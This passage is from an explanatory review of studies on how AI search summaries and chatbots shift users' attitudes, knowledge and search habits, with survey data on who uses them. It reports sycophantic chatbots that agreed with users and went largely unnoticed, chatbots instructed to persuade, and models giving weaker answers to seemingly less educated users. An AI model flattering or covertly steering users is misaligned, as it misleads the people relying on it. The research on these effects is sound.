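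An AI summary may be more likely than a link to change people's minds, because they can read it without clicking. Before AI summaries, Google and other search engines tried to answer questions with "featured snippets", short extracts displayed above the links. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues cite research in which people trusted these extracts enough to reverse their beliefs, even when the extract was wrong.

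### A one-sided summary on a balanced page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested AI summaries directly in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. In April 2025 they showed 2,004 American adults a mock search results page about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order.

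About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The rest also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise either the benefits or the harms. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page. The summaries drew only on the headlines and extracts already on the page, so they added emphasis but no new information. People spent about as long on the page with or without a summary.

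Afterwards, participants rated the product or practice on three six-point scales, such as "harmful" to "beneficial". They also reported their intentions, such as whether they would drink raw milk, and their views on restricting the product or practice. The table shows the effect of a summary compared with no summary, in standard deviations. A plus sign means a shift in favour of the product or practice.

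| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Views on policy | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Both summaries moved attitudes by about the same amount. For behaviour and policy, the effects were weaker overall, and only the summaries of harms had a significant effect by themselves. (Xu and colleagues could not establish that harms were more persuasive than benefits, since the difference between the two kinds of summary might be due to chance.)

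People who read opposite summaries of the same material ended up with attitudes 0.77 points apart on the six-point scale, a large difference for a text that takes under a minute to read. The summary's position had a smaller effect. Summaries at the top moved attitudes more than those in the middle, but this was clear only for summaries of harms, and position made no significant difference to behaviour or policy.

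The researchers made these summaries one-sided on purpose. A real AI summary of raw milk would probably mention both protein and bacteria, so its effect on attitudes could be much smaller. In the Princeton audit, memory slanted the accounts ChatGPT actually gave only slightly by comparison. The experiment is better evidence of how readers respond to one-sided summaries than of how often they see them.

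### Which readers move most

The same summary could change some people's minds more than others'. Xu and colleagues tested whether the effect differed for people who were unfamiliar with the issue and for people who trusted AI in general.

Lower familiarity with an issue increased the effect of the summaries in two of six tests. When the summary described benefits, each step down the six-point familiarity scale made the shift in attitudes about 0.19 points larger, and intentions followed the same pattern. The shifts in attitudes of two people three steps apart would therefore differ by more than the summary's average effect, which was 0.375 points. Familiarity made no significant difference to the effect of these summaries on policy views, or to any effect of the summaries of harms. For intentions, the trend with the summaries of harms was in the opposite direction, and people who knew the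 issue better shifted more.

Trust in AI more consistently predicted how much the summaries affected people. In four of six tests, effects were larger among people who trusted AI: the summaries of benefits had more effect on their attitudes and intentions, and the summaries of harms had more effect on their intentions and policy views.

Another weakness of the familiarity result is that the researchers asked about familiarity only after people had seen the page, to avoid drawing attention to the topic in advance. Someone whose view shifted after reading a surprising summary may then have decided that they hadn't known much about raw milk, so the shift may partly explain the low familiarity rating. Still, the result is in line with the Indian election experiment, and people with few facts of their own plausibly give more weight to the ones on the screen.

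Being easy to persuade can help readers when the information is accurate. Suppose readers unfamiliar with an issue start 0.4 points further from the evidence than familiar readers. If an accurate summary moves the unfamiliar group 0.6 points towards the evidence and the familiar group 0.2 points, the gap closes. If a misleading summary moves both groups the same distances away from the evidence, the gap doubles to 0.8 points. The quality of a chatbot's answers therefore determines whether it narrows or widens the gap when unfamiliar readers are easier to persuade. This is another reason to worry about incomplete answers in Spanish or Hindi, if their readers also have less to check them against.

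### The default slant of a history summary

A model will write a one-sided text when told to, but people usually just ask a question. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment that tested both kinds of request. Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues at Yale and Rutgers had 1,912 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that demanded greater representation of ethnic minorities in academia. Some read the Wikipedia entries. Others read a summary that GPT-4o had written in response to a neutral request, or with a liberal or conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

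Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to promote social justice. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, gives the averages on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the neutral-request summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.10 points, or 2.5% of the scale's range.

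This result matters because nobody had asked for a slant. The choice of emphasis in an accurate answer was enough to move opinion slightly, as with the two accurate accounts of a tariff. But "liberal" here means more liberal than after reading Wikipedia, so the comparison can't show which text was closer to neutral. A count of mentions in search results depends on its baseline in the same way.

Summaries with a deliberately liberal framing changed the views of liberals, moderates and conservatives, while those with a conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives. Perhaps people resist a framing that conflicts with their politics, although that wouldn't explain why the liberal framing influenced conservatives. An effect can also be significant in one group but not in another even when the groups don't differ.

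Karell told Dolan that the team chose little-known events because people have fewer fixed opinions about them. Karell would have expected no effect for the September 11 attacks. Tariffs probably fall in between, since most people have heard of them but few could say who pays them.

### One-sided questions

In these experiments, everyone in a group read the same text, but chatbot users partly choose what they read because the answer depends on what they ask.

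Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether searching with a chatbot leads people to ask more one-sided questions. Their two experiments used data from 263 of the 272 Americans they recruited. Each participant researched universal health care, student debt or federal funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a GPT-4 chatbot with or without links to its sources. In the first experiment, all the systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents per topic.

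For each person, the researchers subtracted the share of queries that opposed the person's existing view from the share that supported it. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points for ordinary search, 15.0 for the chatbot and 16.2 for the chatbot with links, so adding links made little difference. For every 20 questions people asked the chatbot, about three more supported their view than opposed it.

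One explanation for chatbot users' more one-sided questions is that people type keywords into a search box but talk to a chatbot, and talking brings out opinions. One participant complained that American colleges were greedy before asking about student debt. But web searchers could also be one-sided in choosing which results to open, and they opened an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. Chatbot users didn't choose from a list of results, so their questions don't prove that they read more one-sided material.

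In the first experiment, the chatbot didn't change people's attitudes on the topic, and their essays were no more one-sided than those of web searchers. The chatbot's balanced answers may have offset its users' one-sided questions. But when participants later read two new articles, one on each side, chatbot users favoured the one they agreed with by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for web searchers.

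In the second experiment, the researchers added chatbots instructed to write answers biased toward one side, using only documents that were neutral or supported that side.

| | Agrees with the user | Neutral | Disagrees with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sidedness of queries | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| One-sidedness of the final essay | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Shift towards the user's original side (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

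A chatbot that agreed with people almost tripled the one-sidedness of their questions. It had a small effect on their attitudes, which fell just short of statistical significance. Users' ratings of its bias did not differ significantly from ratings of the neutral version, though users did notice when a chatbot disagreed with them. Sycophancy may therefore be hard for users to detect, because an answer that confirms what they think seems fair.

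Arguing back did little good. The disagreeable chatbot made essays more balanced, but not the questions people asked.

### Narrow queries and broader results

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, examined the same problem, from the questions people ask to the beliefs they form, along with possible remedies. Their 21 studies had 9,906 participants and used Google, ChatGPT, Microsoft's AI-powered Bing and systems the researchers built.

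Researchers first asked people to write search terms about subjects such as caffeine, crime and nuclear energy. Depending on the subject, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned in one direction, usually toward what the person already believed. The correlations between people's beliefs and the slant of their search terms were weak, at 0.13 to 0.24. When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34, yet only 8% said they had been trying to confirm their belief, which suggests that most one-sided searching was unintentional.

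The researchers then assigned the search terms at random, so some people googled "Nuclear energy is good" and others "Nuclear energy is bad". The two groups' opinions afterwards differed by 1.39 standard deviations. For crime rates, the difference was only 0.29. To check that the wording of the terms wasn't responsible, the researchers gave other people different terms about caffeine but secretly showed everyone the same results, and found no difference in their beliefs.

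ChatGPT 3.5 produced similar differences, of about half a standard deviation for nuclear energy, crime and petrol prices, even though its answers also mentioned the opposing view. The search affected a real choice in one study with Dutch students, where 52% of those who had searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

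Asking users to correct the problem themselves didn't work very well. Having them run a second search of their own made no detectable difference, although that study had only 130 participants. Asking people beforehand to imagine how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs roughly halved the gap between the two groups, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

Changing the results is the best-tested remedy, with four experiments and 2,089 participants. In one, a custom search engine alternated results for the user's own term with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". In another, people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version was instructed to give the most relevant and accurate answer and the other to give a balanced answer with several perspectives, and both stayed within about 250 words. People who got the balanced answer became more positive about ageing,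 with an average rating of 3.98, compared with 3.40 for the other group.

In all four experiments, people found the broader results just as useful and relevant as the narrow ones. That makes broadening results a practical remedy, since a company could add a sentence to a chatbot's instructions asking for broader answers without annoying its users. Someone who asked how much tariffs cost families would still learn that, along with how much revenue the tariffs raised and whom they protected.

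In another study by Leung and Urminsky, broad search results reduced the influence of earlier beliefs only slightly. They compared people who searched for caffeine's effects in their own words with people who had to use a balanced search term. Two people who began two points apart would end up about 1.3 points apart after using their own words and 1.1 after the balanced search.

A change in the average opinion also doesn't show that people became better informed. On caffeine or ageing, where the evidence is mixed, hearing both sides probably helps. But if someone asks whether Ukraine bombed a monastery that Russia shelled, an answer with "several perspectives" could make their beliefs less accurate. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broadening may expose some people to more misinformation and may have less effect on strongly partisan subjects, which they mostly avoided.

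### Learning from a chatbot and from a search engine

The experiments described so far measured opinions, but the levelling argument is about knowledge. Lennart Luettgau, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations tested effects on knowledge in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*.

In the first trial, 1,147 people in the UK rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again. Ratings on the other two topics showed how much answers changed without research.

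After doing research, people believed more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, and whether they used a chatbot made almost no difference. In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated effect of doing research was 0.26, and using a chatbot added an estimated 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to +0.13. This difference fell within the range that the researchers had decided in advance was too small to matter. Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, in 18 minutes on average compared with 20 for the others.

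People who researched the topics with either tool also came to agree more with progressive statements about them and less with conservative ones. The shift was the same size for both tools. If the researchers had tested only the chatbots, they might have attributed the shift to the models' slant. It could instead reflect the material available on these four topics, or the facts themselves.

Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two nationally representative American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. Here too, people who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantially more than people who used Google.

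These results are evidence against the fear that chatbots generally leave people misinformed. They are weaker evidence for levelling, because two groups can gain the same amount on average while the gap within each one grows. A test of levelling would have to compare the gains of people who knew little beforehand with those of people who knew a lot. The trials also gave everyone a topic and time to research it, which by design removed differences in how often each group asked. Those differences were the larger cause of the gap in the earlier worked example.

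The evidence on who learns more is patchy. In *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study in the US and India, people's engagement with a chatbot and their confidence in their ability to take part in politics mattered more for learning than the chatbot's explanations. This suggests chatbots may help confident people most. But in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), an evaluation of a voting-advice chatbot, people with moderately low political confidence were more likely than the most confident to report learning a lot, though this study relied on people's own judgment of what they had learned. Jaidka and Furniturewala report that searching with a chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

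The models in Luettgau's trials are also out of date and lacked the web search that most chatbots now have. Search could make answers more current, but it could also bring in unreliable sources such as the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The search engines used for comparison have also changed, and many now put an AI summary above the links.

### Informing and persuading

Effects are much larger in experiments that use a chatbot to try to change people's minds. heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising* reports on experiments before elections in the United States, Great Britain and Poland, including work by Lin and colleagues. In some cases, preferences moved by ten percentage points.

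In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes such conversations effective. The study included nearly 77,000 participants in the UK and 91,000 conversations, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). The researchers gave each person a political issue, measured their attitude towards it on a scale from 0 to 100, and varied the model, its training and its persuasion strategy. *Tailored to you* notes that using personal information about the participant had only a small effect compared with those changes.

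A chatbot told to persuade people chooses the arguments most likely to work and keeps answering objections. It isn't trying to persuade when someone asks how a tariff works, even if its answer leans to one side. The ten-point shifts therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of an ordinary answer. The history experiment, which found a difference of a tenth of a point, gives a closer estimate.

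Telling a chatbot to persuade doesn't always make it more persuasive, either. In a second trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither version changed beliefs more than the ordinary GPT-4o did. The participants had come to look up facts, and the comparison was with another chatbot rather than with no conversation, which leaves less room for an effect. The result also makes it harder to predict the effects of sycophancy, which clearly changed what people asked in Sharma's experiment but didn't detectably change what they believed in Luettgau's.

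### How long the effects last

Nearly all of these researchers measured beliefs in the same session as the reading. Xu's participants typically finished the whole study in under five minutes, so the data can't show whether their attitudes had returned to normal by the evening. An effect that lasts an hour would matter to an election only if people read the account shortly before voting.

Small effects could also build up. Karell suggests this might happen to people who often ask chatbots about history, but the history experiment didn't test it. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025), Epstein and colleagues report that shifts grew with repeated exposure to similarly biased content, but Wang and Liu found that most of the effect came from the first search. Outside an experiment, people also encounter opposing views from friends, headlines and other search results.

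Experiments that last several days are rare. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people had five daily conversations with a chatbot. Changes in how useful and competent they found it came mainly from repeated use, not from personalisation. The conversations were about relationships, so the results provide little evidence about political beliefs.

### What happens when people can choose

The participants in these experiments had to look at what the researchers gave them. Xu's results page was a still image with links that didn't work, so a sceptical reader couldn't open the source. Outside an experiment, people can scroll past the summary, check it or never search at all. The effect on the public would be smaller if many people ignored the summary, but it could be larger if the people who read it most were also the ones who trust AI most.

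Conversations are also harder to study because each participant helps to write the text. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a therapist and an internet troll who are both given an uncivil chatbot and have very different conversations with it, partly because of who they are. Random assignment can establish the average effect of being given that chatbot, but not the effect of any particular thing it wrote. Similarly, if people who ask more follow-up questions learn more, the questions may have helped, or the same people may have learned more from a newspaper too.

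To study something closer to ordinary use, researchers could give randomly chosen people free access to a chatbot for several months, let them choose what to ask, and test what they know before and after.

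## Who uses AI answers, and who checks them

The participants in those experiments read what researchers gave them, but in ordinary life most people probably come across AI answers without asking for them, in the summaries on search pages. In August 2026, 77% of American adults told the polling organisation Pew Research Center that they saw such summaries at least sometimes. According to Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, 59% saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. The summaries may have become more common, people may have become better at noticing them, or both.

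Far fewer people get news from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports from the same survey that 15% did so at least sometimes, up from 9%. About two thirds never did, and only 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans get news from search engines at least sometimes. An audit of Google's AI Overviews therefore probably covers answers with more readers than an audit of any chatbot's news answers would.

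The percentages depend heavily on how the question is asked. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked chatbot users in February 2026 whether they ever used one to get news, and those who said yes made up 13% of all adults. In August, 35% of adults said they got news from chatbots often, sometimes or rarely. Growth can't explain the difference, because the figure on that scale was already 25% in August 2025. Perhaps people who once asked a chatbot about a headline answer "no" to a yes-or-no question but "rarely" when they have the option.

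### Age, income and education

The February survey found large differences in chatbot use by age and income. Republicans and Democrats used chatbots about equally, although more Democrats had heard a lot about them.

| | Use a chatbot | Have heard a lot about chatbots | Have heard nothing about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 66% | 5% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 20% | 30% |
| Lower income | 41% | 36% | 20% |
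| Upper income | 66% | 59% | 4% |
| White | 46% | 41% | 13% |
| Hispanic | 49% | 41% | 16% |
| Black | 49% | 44% | 17% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 70% | 68% | 5% |
| Republicans and leaners | 49% | 39% | 13% |
| Democrats and leaners | 50% | 49% | 11% |

Men and women were about equally likely to use a chatbot, but 27% of men used one daily, compared with 20% of women.

AI summaries reach people who would never open a chatbot, but like chatbot users, the people who see them often tend to be younger and college-educated. In August 2025, 62% of adults under 30 said they often saw AI summaries, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. So did 57% of college graduates and 38% of other adults. The real differences in exposure may be smaller, because these figures are based on what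 people noticed, and those who have heard a lot about AI are more likely to recognise a summary as AI.

### Why estimates of election use run from 8% to 40%

Tameez reports that between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how pollsters ask. The 40% comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, two American non-profits, and the 8% comes from Pew. Tameez links the 8% to Pew's June report on AI in general, but that report's published questions don't cover elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) gives the same figure, from a later survey of 5,273 adults conducted from 12 to 18 October.

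Other poll figures fall between these or above them, including those from Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a Change Research poll of registered voters in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, and British polling in the newsletter *Voters are using AI to fact check*.

| Source | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, October 2026 | Using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections | 8% |
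| Change Research, May 2026 | Planning to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
| British figures, 2026 | Having used a chatbot or AI search for information about that year's elections | 20% |
| National Conference on Citizenship and Carter Center | Having used AI for election-related information (Tameez's description) | 40% |
| Verasight, April 2026 | Ever using chatbots to inform oneself about politics | about 44% |

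Pew's question is the narrowest. Someone who asked ChatGPT about tariffs in July, or who read an AI summary about a candidate, could truthfully answer no. Verasight's question covers politics in general, and its 44% includes everyone who didn't answer "never", even people who have done this once or twice.

The 40% probably comes from a broad question too, because "AI" covers more than chatbots and "have used" covers more than the current election. The Pew and Verasight figures differ by 36 points although both are about chatbots, so wording could explain most of the range, and differences between the samples may explain some of it.

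Pew's figure of 8% is the most useful for judging how many voters a bad chatbot answer could affect in one election, although it leaves out AI summaries. It still represents some 20 million people, but only about 420 people in the sample, so dividing them by education or party would give rough figures. The Change Research poll found that young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to plan to use chatbots this way.

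### Where AI summaries appear

A person's country and how they type a query also affect whether they get an AI answer. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries on Google in 2024 and 2025 and collected 2.8 million results for 243 countries, a count that must include territories.

AI Overviews appeared in 7 of these countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. In most countries that had them, they appeared for 55–70% of the queries, but the share was only 7.4% in Iceland and 8.3% in Somalia. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had none. A French speaker could therefore get an AI answer in Geneva but only links in Lyon for the same question. The queries were the same in both years, so the increase must have come from Google, not changes in how people search.

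In Aral and colleagues' US sample, the share of queries that produced an AI Overview rose from 42% to 67%, but Pew found one in only 18% of real American searches from March 2025. Aral and colleagues sampled queries from collections such as Natural Questions, which consists of questions people typed into Google, while Pew counted everything its participants typed, presumably including the names of websites they wanted to open. The 67% is therefore a better estimate of how often people get an AI summary when they ask a question, and the 18% of how often they get one across all searches.

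In the worldwide results for 2025, questions produced an AI Overview 60% of the time, statements 37%, and searches for a particular website 12%. General-knowledge queries produced one 65% of the time and shopping queries 13%. So two people with the same interest in tariffs can differ in whether they see an AI Overview because one types a full question and the other types two words.

The share of queries with AI answers rose most for Covid, from 1% to 66%. Aral and colleagues attribute this to President Trump's reversal of the previous government's policy on misinformation, and write that the change came "almost overnight". Their data can't establish the timing or the cause, because they measured only once in each year and Google may simply have become more willing to answer health questions. More troubling, only half of the AI answers about Covid showed any sources, compared with 92% of answers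 on other subjects.

Aral and colleagues also compared the sources in AI Overviews with those in Google's ordinary results. The AI answers linked more often to the 1,000 most-visited websites and less often to obscure ones. They cited fewer sources that the site Media Bias/Fact Check rates as highly credible and more that it rates as unreliable. They also cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones. The direction of these differences is fairly certain, but with 2.8 million results, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The political comparison is with Google's ordinary links, so it doesn't show that the sources in AI Overviews lean right overall.

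The text of the AI answers was less varied than that of ordinary results in every category. Kirsten and colleagues found that generative systems covered about as many concepts as Google's first page, but that is a different measure. An answer can mention most of the main concepts while giving fewer versions of each, and a reader who sees one version may not realise that anyone disputes it.

### Clicking and checking

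If AI answers draw on a narrower set of sources, it matters whether readers check other sources. The best-known evidence is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which used an app to record the address of every page that 900 American adults visited in March 2025. In April, the researchers repeated each of the participants' 68,879 different Google searches, and 12,593 of them produced an AI summary.

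| What people did next | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went elsewhere (the remainder) | about 65% | about 69% |

People clicked ordinary links about half as often when the search results included an AI summary, and they hardly ever opened the pages it cited. But the study did not randomly assign the summaries, and the searches that produce them differ from those that don't, which may explain some of the gap in clicks. For example, someone who types "how many ounces in a cup" may see the number on the results page without clicking, while someone who types the name of their bank wants to go to the bank's site.

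A difference in the kinds of search could produce these figures by itself. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 searches are questions, and people click a link after 5% of them. The other 800 are searches of other kinds, with a click rate of 16%. Suppose summaries appear for 60% of the questions, the rate Pew found for searches beginning with words such as "who" or "why", and for 8% of the rest, and that they have no effect on anyone's behaviour. The click rates are then

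with a summary: (120 × 0.05 + 64 × 0.16) / 184 = 8.8%

without a summary: (80 × 0.05 + 736 × 0.16) / 816 = 14.9%

These are almost exactly the totals Pew found, 9% and 15%. The true click rates for each kind of search are probably different, and summaries probably reduce clicking. Aral and colleagues cite two randomised experiments in which people with AI search tools spent half as long on a task and made fewer queries. But Pew's comparison can't show how much of the fall in clicks the summaries caused.

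A click is also a poor measure of checking. Some people open a link to read more or to buy something, without doubting the summary. Others check without clicking, by comparing the summary with the extracts below it, searching again in different words or going directly to a news site they trust. Pew counts people who search again or go directly to a news site in the remainder, along with people who had moved on to something else. Many answers don't need checking, because little depends on them or the reader already knows enough to judge them.

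The 1% is a share of visits, not of people. The average participant made about 14 searches that produced a summary that month. If each visit had an independent 1% chance of a click on a source, about 13% of people with 14 visits would open at least one source during the month. A few careful readers may account for most of the clicks. Either way, almost nobody who saw a given summary opened the pages it cited, so readers would usually not have checked a false or one-sided sentence against its source.

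Reed reports that Americans often use search engines to check whether a news story is true, and Van Green reports that fact-checking is among the main reasons people ask chatbots about the elections. Both habits can lead to another AI answer. Someone who doubts ChatGPT's estimate about tariffs and searches Google may get an AI summary that repeats it. The agreement is a useful check if the two systems used different pages, but much less useful if both relied on the same one.

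### Trust and skill

Links can reassure readers who never open them. In an experiment that Aral and colleagues describe, adding references to AI search results made people trust the results more, even when the links were wrong or invented. Trust rose more among less educated people and among those who didn't work in technology.

That seems at odds with Pew's 2025 survey. Among people who had seen AI summaries, 50% of those with lower incomes had at least some trust in them, compared with 63% of those with upper incomes. But income is not the same as education, and the survey measured how much people trust summaries in general, while the experiment measured how much a reference changes that trust. People who trust summaries less to begin with could still gain more trust from a reference.

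Aral and colleagues propose that companies link each claim in a summary to the passage that supports it, which would make checking quicker. They cite a 2025 audit in which clinicians confirmed that about 30% of one leading system's individual claims lacked support in the cited sources. An unsupported claim may still be true. But if the mere presence of references raises trust, adding more could make people more confident without making them check more, so an experiment would have to measure both confidence and checking.

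There is little direct evidence on who is good at asking AI questions and checking its answers. Surveys mostly measure confidence instead. Gottfried and colleagues report that about 30% of adults under 30 were very or extremely confident in using chatbots, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. Much of that gap exists because fewer older people use chatbots. Dividing each figure by the share of that age group who use chatbots gives the share of users who were confident, which is roughly 45% for the younger group and 26% for the older one. The same calculation gives 44% for male users and 32% for female users.

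Confident users may not be more skilled. People who trust their own ability may write better questions, or they may accept answers that a less confident user would check. In the two randomised experiments, people using AI search did about as well as people using ordinary search when the AI was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong.

How often people notice errors is a little closer to a measure of checking. Haner reports that 57% of people who ever get news from chatbots at least sometimes come across information they think is inaccurate. That could mean the answers are often wrong or the readers are alert, and it leaves out the errors they missed. A group that reported few errors might be getting better answers or just believing more of them.

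### Free and paid models

Income differences could matter in another way if people who pay for a chatbot get better answers. This is plausible because companies often reserve their slower models, or heavier use of them, for subscribers. The slower ChatGPT setting that Jiang and colleagues recorded retrieved about three times as many pages per answer as the fast ones.

But a more expensive model is not always more accurate. In the February test of same-day news, Google's lighter model, Gemini 3 Flash, did slightly better than the larger Gemini 3 Pro, and both did much better than GPT-4o-mini. For news, the company and the age of the model may therefore matter more than a paid subscription.

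When Gottfried and colleagues surveyed adults about which AI brands they used, 44% used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. A brand doesn't identify the model, since one person may use ChatGPT on a fast free setting and another on a slow paid one. It is plausible but unproven that paying gives people access to better answers. To establish this, researchers would need to find out which model each income group uses and then test those models in the consumer products on the same questions.

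### Do the people who get weaker answers rely on them more?

The available evidence mostly suggests that less educated people encounter AI answers less often. In Pew's surveys, people without a degree saw AI summaries less often, and people with lower incomes used chatbots less. However, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that older models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less educated.

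Lower use offers some protection from bad answers, but it also means missing good ones. The income figures can be put into the earlier example of the knowledge gap, which narrowed only if the tool corrected group B's errors at more than two thirds of the rate for group A's. If 66% of A and 41% of B used a chatbot, and users in both groups asked equally often and got equally accurate answers, B's rate would be 62% of A's. The gap would grow very slightly, even though the chatbot treated everyone the same. (The starting scores are invented, so this only shows that the difference in use is large enough to matter.)

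AI answers about voting rules were less complete in Spanish than in English. Hispanic adults use chatbots about as much as white adults do. Pew interviewed people in both languages, but its published figures don't show which language they use with a chatbot. Many Hispanic Americans may ask in English and get the fuller answer. The people at most risk are those who ask in Spanish and have no other good source, and a survey of all Hispanic adults can't show how many there are.

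Answers to news questions were less accurate in Hindi than in English, and the share of queries in India with an AI Overview rose by 54% in a year. But the question set that Aral and colleagues name is in English, so their figures may not describe what people in India see when they search in Hindi.

*Voters are using AI to fact check* reports that one in five adults in Britain, or more than 10 million people, used a chatbot or AI search to find out about the 2026 elections. The think tank Demos found that AI services gave misinformation, including invented scandals and wrong election dates, in response to 34% of its questions about three Scottish constituencies. But those adults didn't necessarily ask the questions Demos tested, and neither figure compares one group of voters with another.

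None of these studies measured both the quality of the answers that particular groups received and how much those groups relied on them, so it remains unproven that groups who get weaker answers also rely on them more. Pew's browsing study came close to having the necessary data. It recorded what 900 people searched for and saved the summaries those searches produced. Researchers could grade a sample of the summaries and compare their accuracy by the searcher's education, although a summary collected in April may differ from the one the person saw in March.

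Even that would measure use, not reliance. An economist who asks a chatbot about tariffs every day may also read two newspapers and the official statistics, and will probably notice if an answer leaves out the cost to households. A retired cleaner who asks once a month and reads nothing else on the subject may not notice. The cleaner depends more on the answer being right, but a survey would show the economist as the heavier user.
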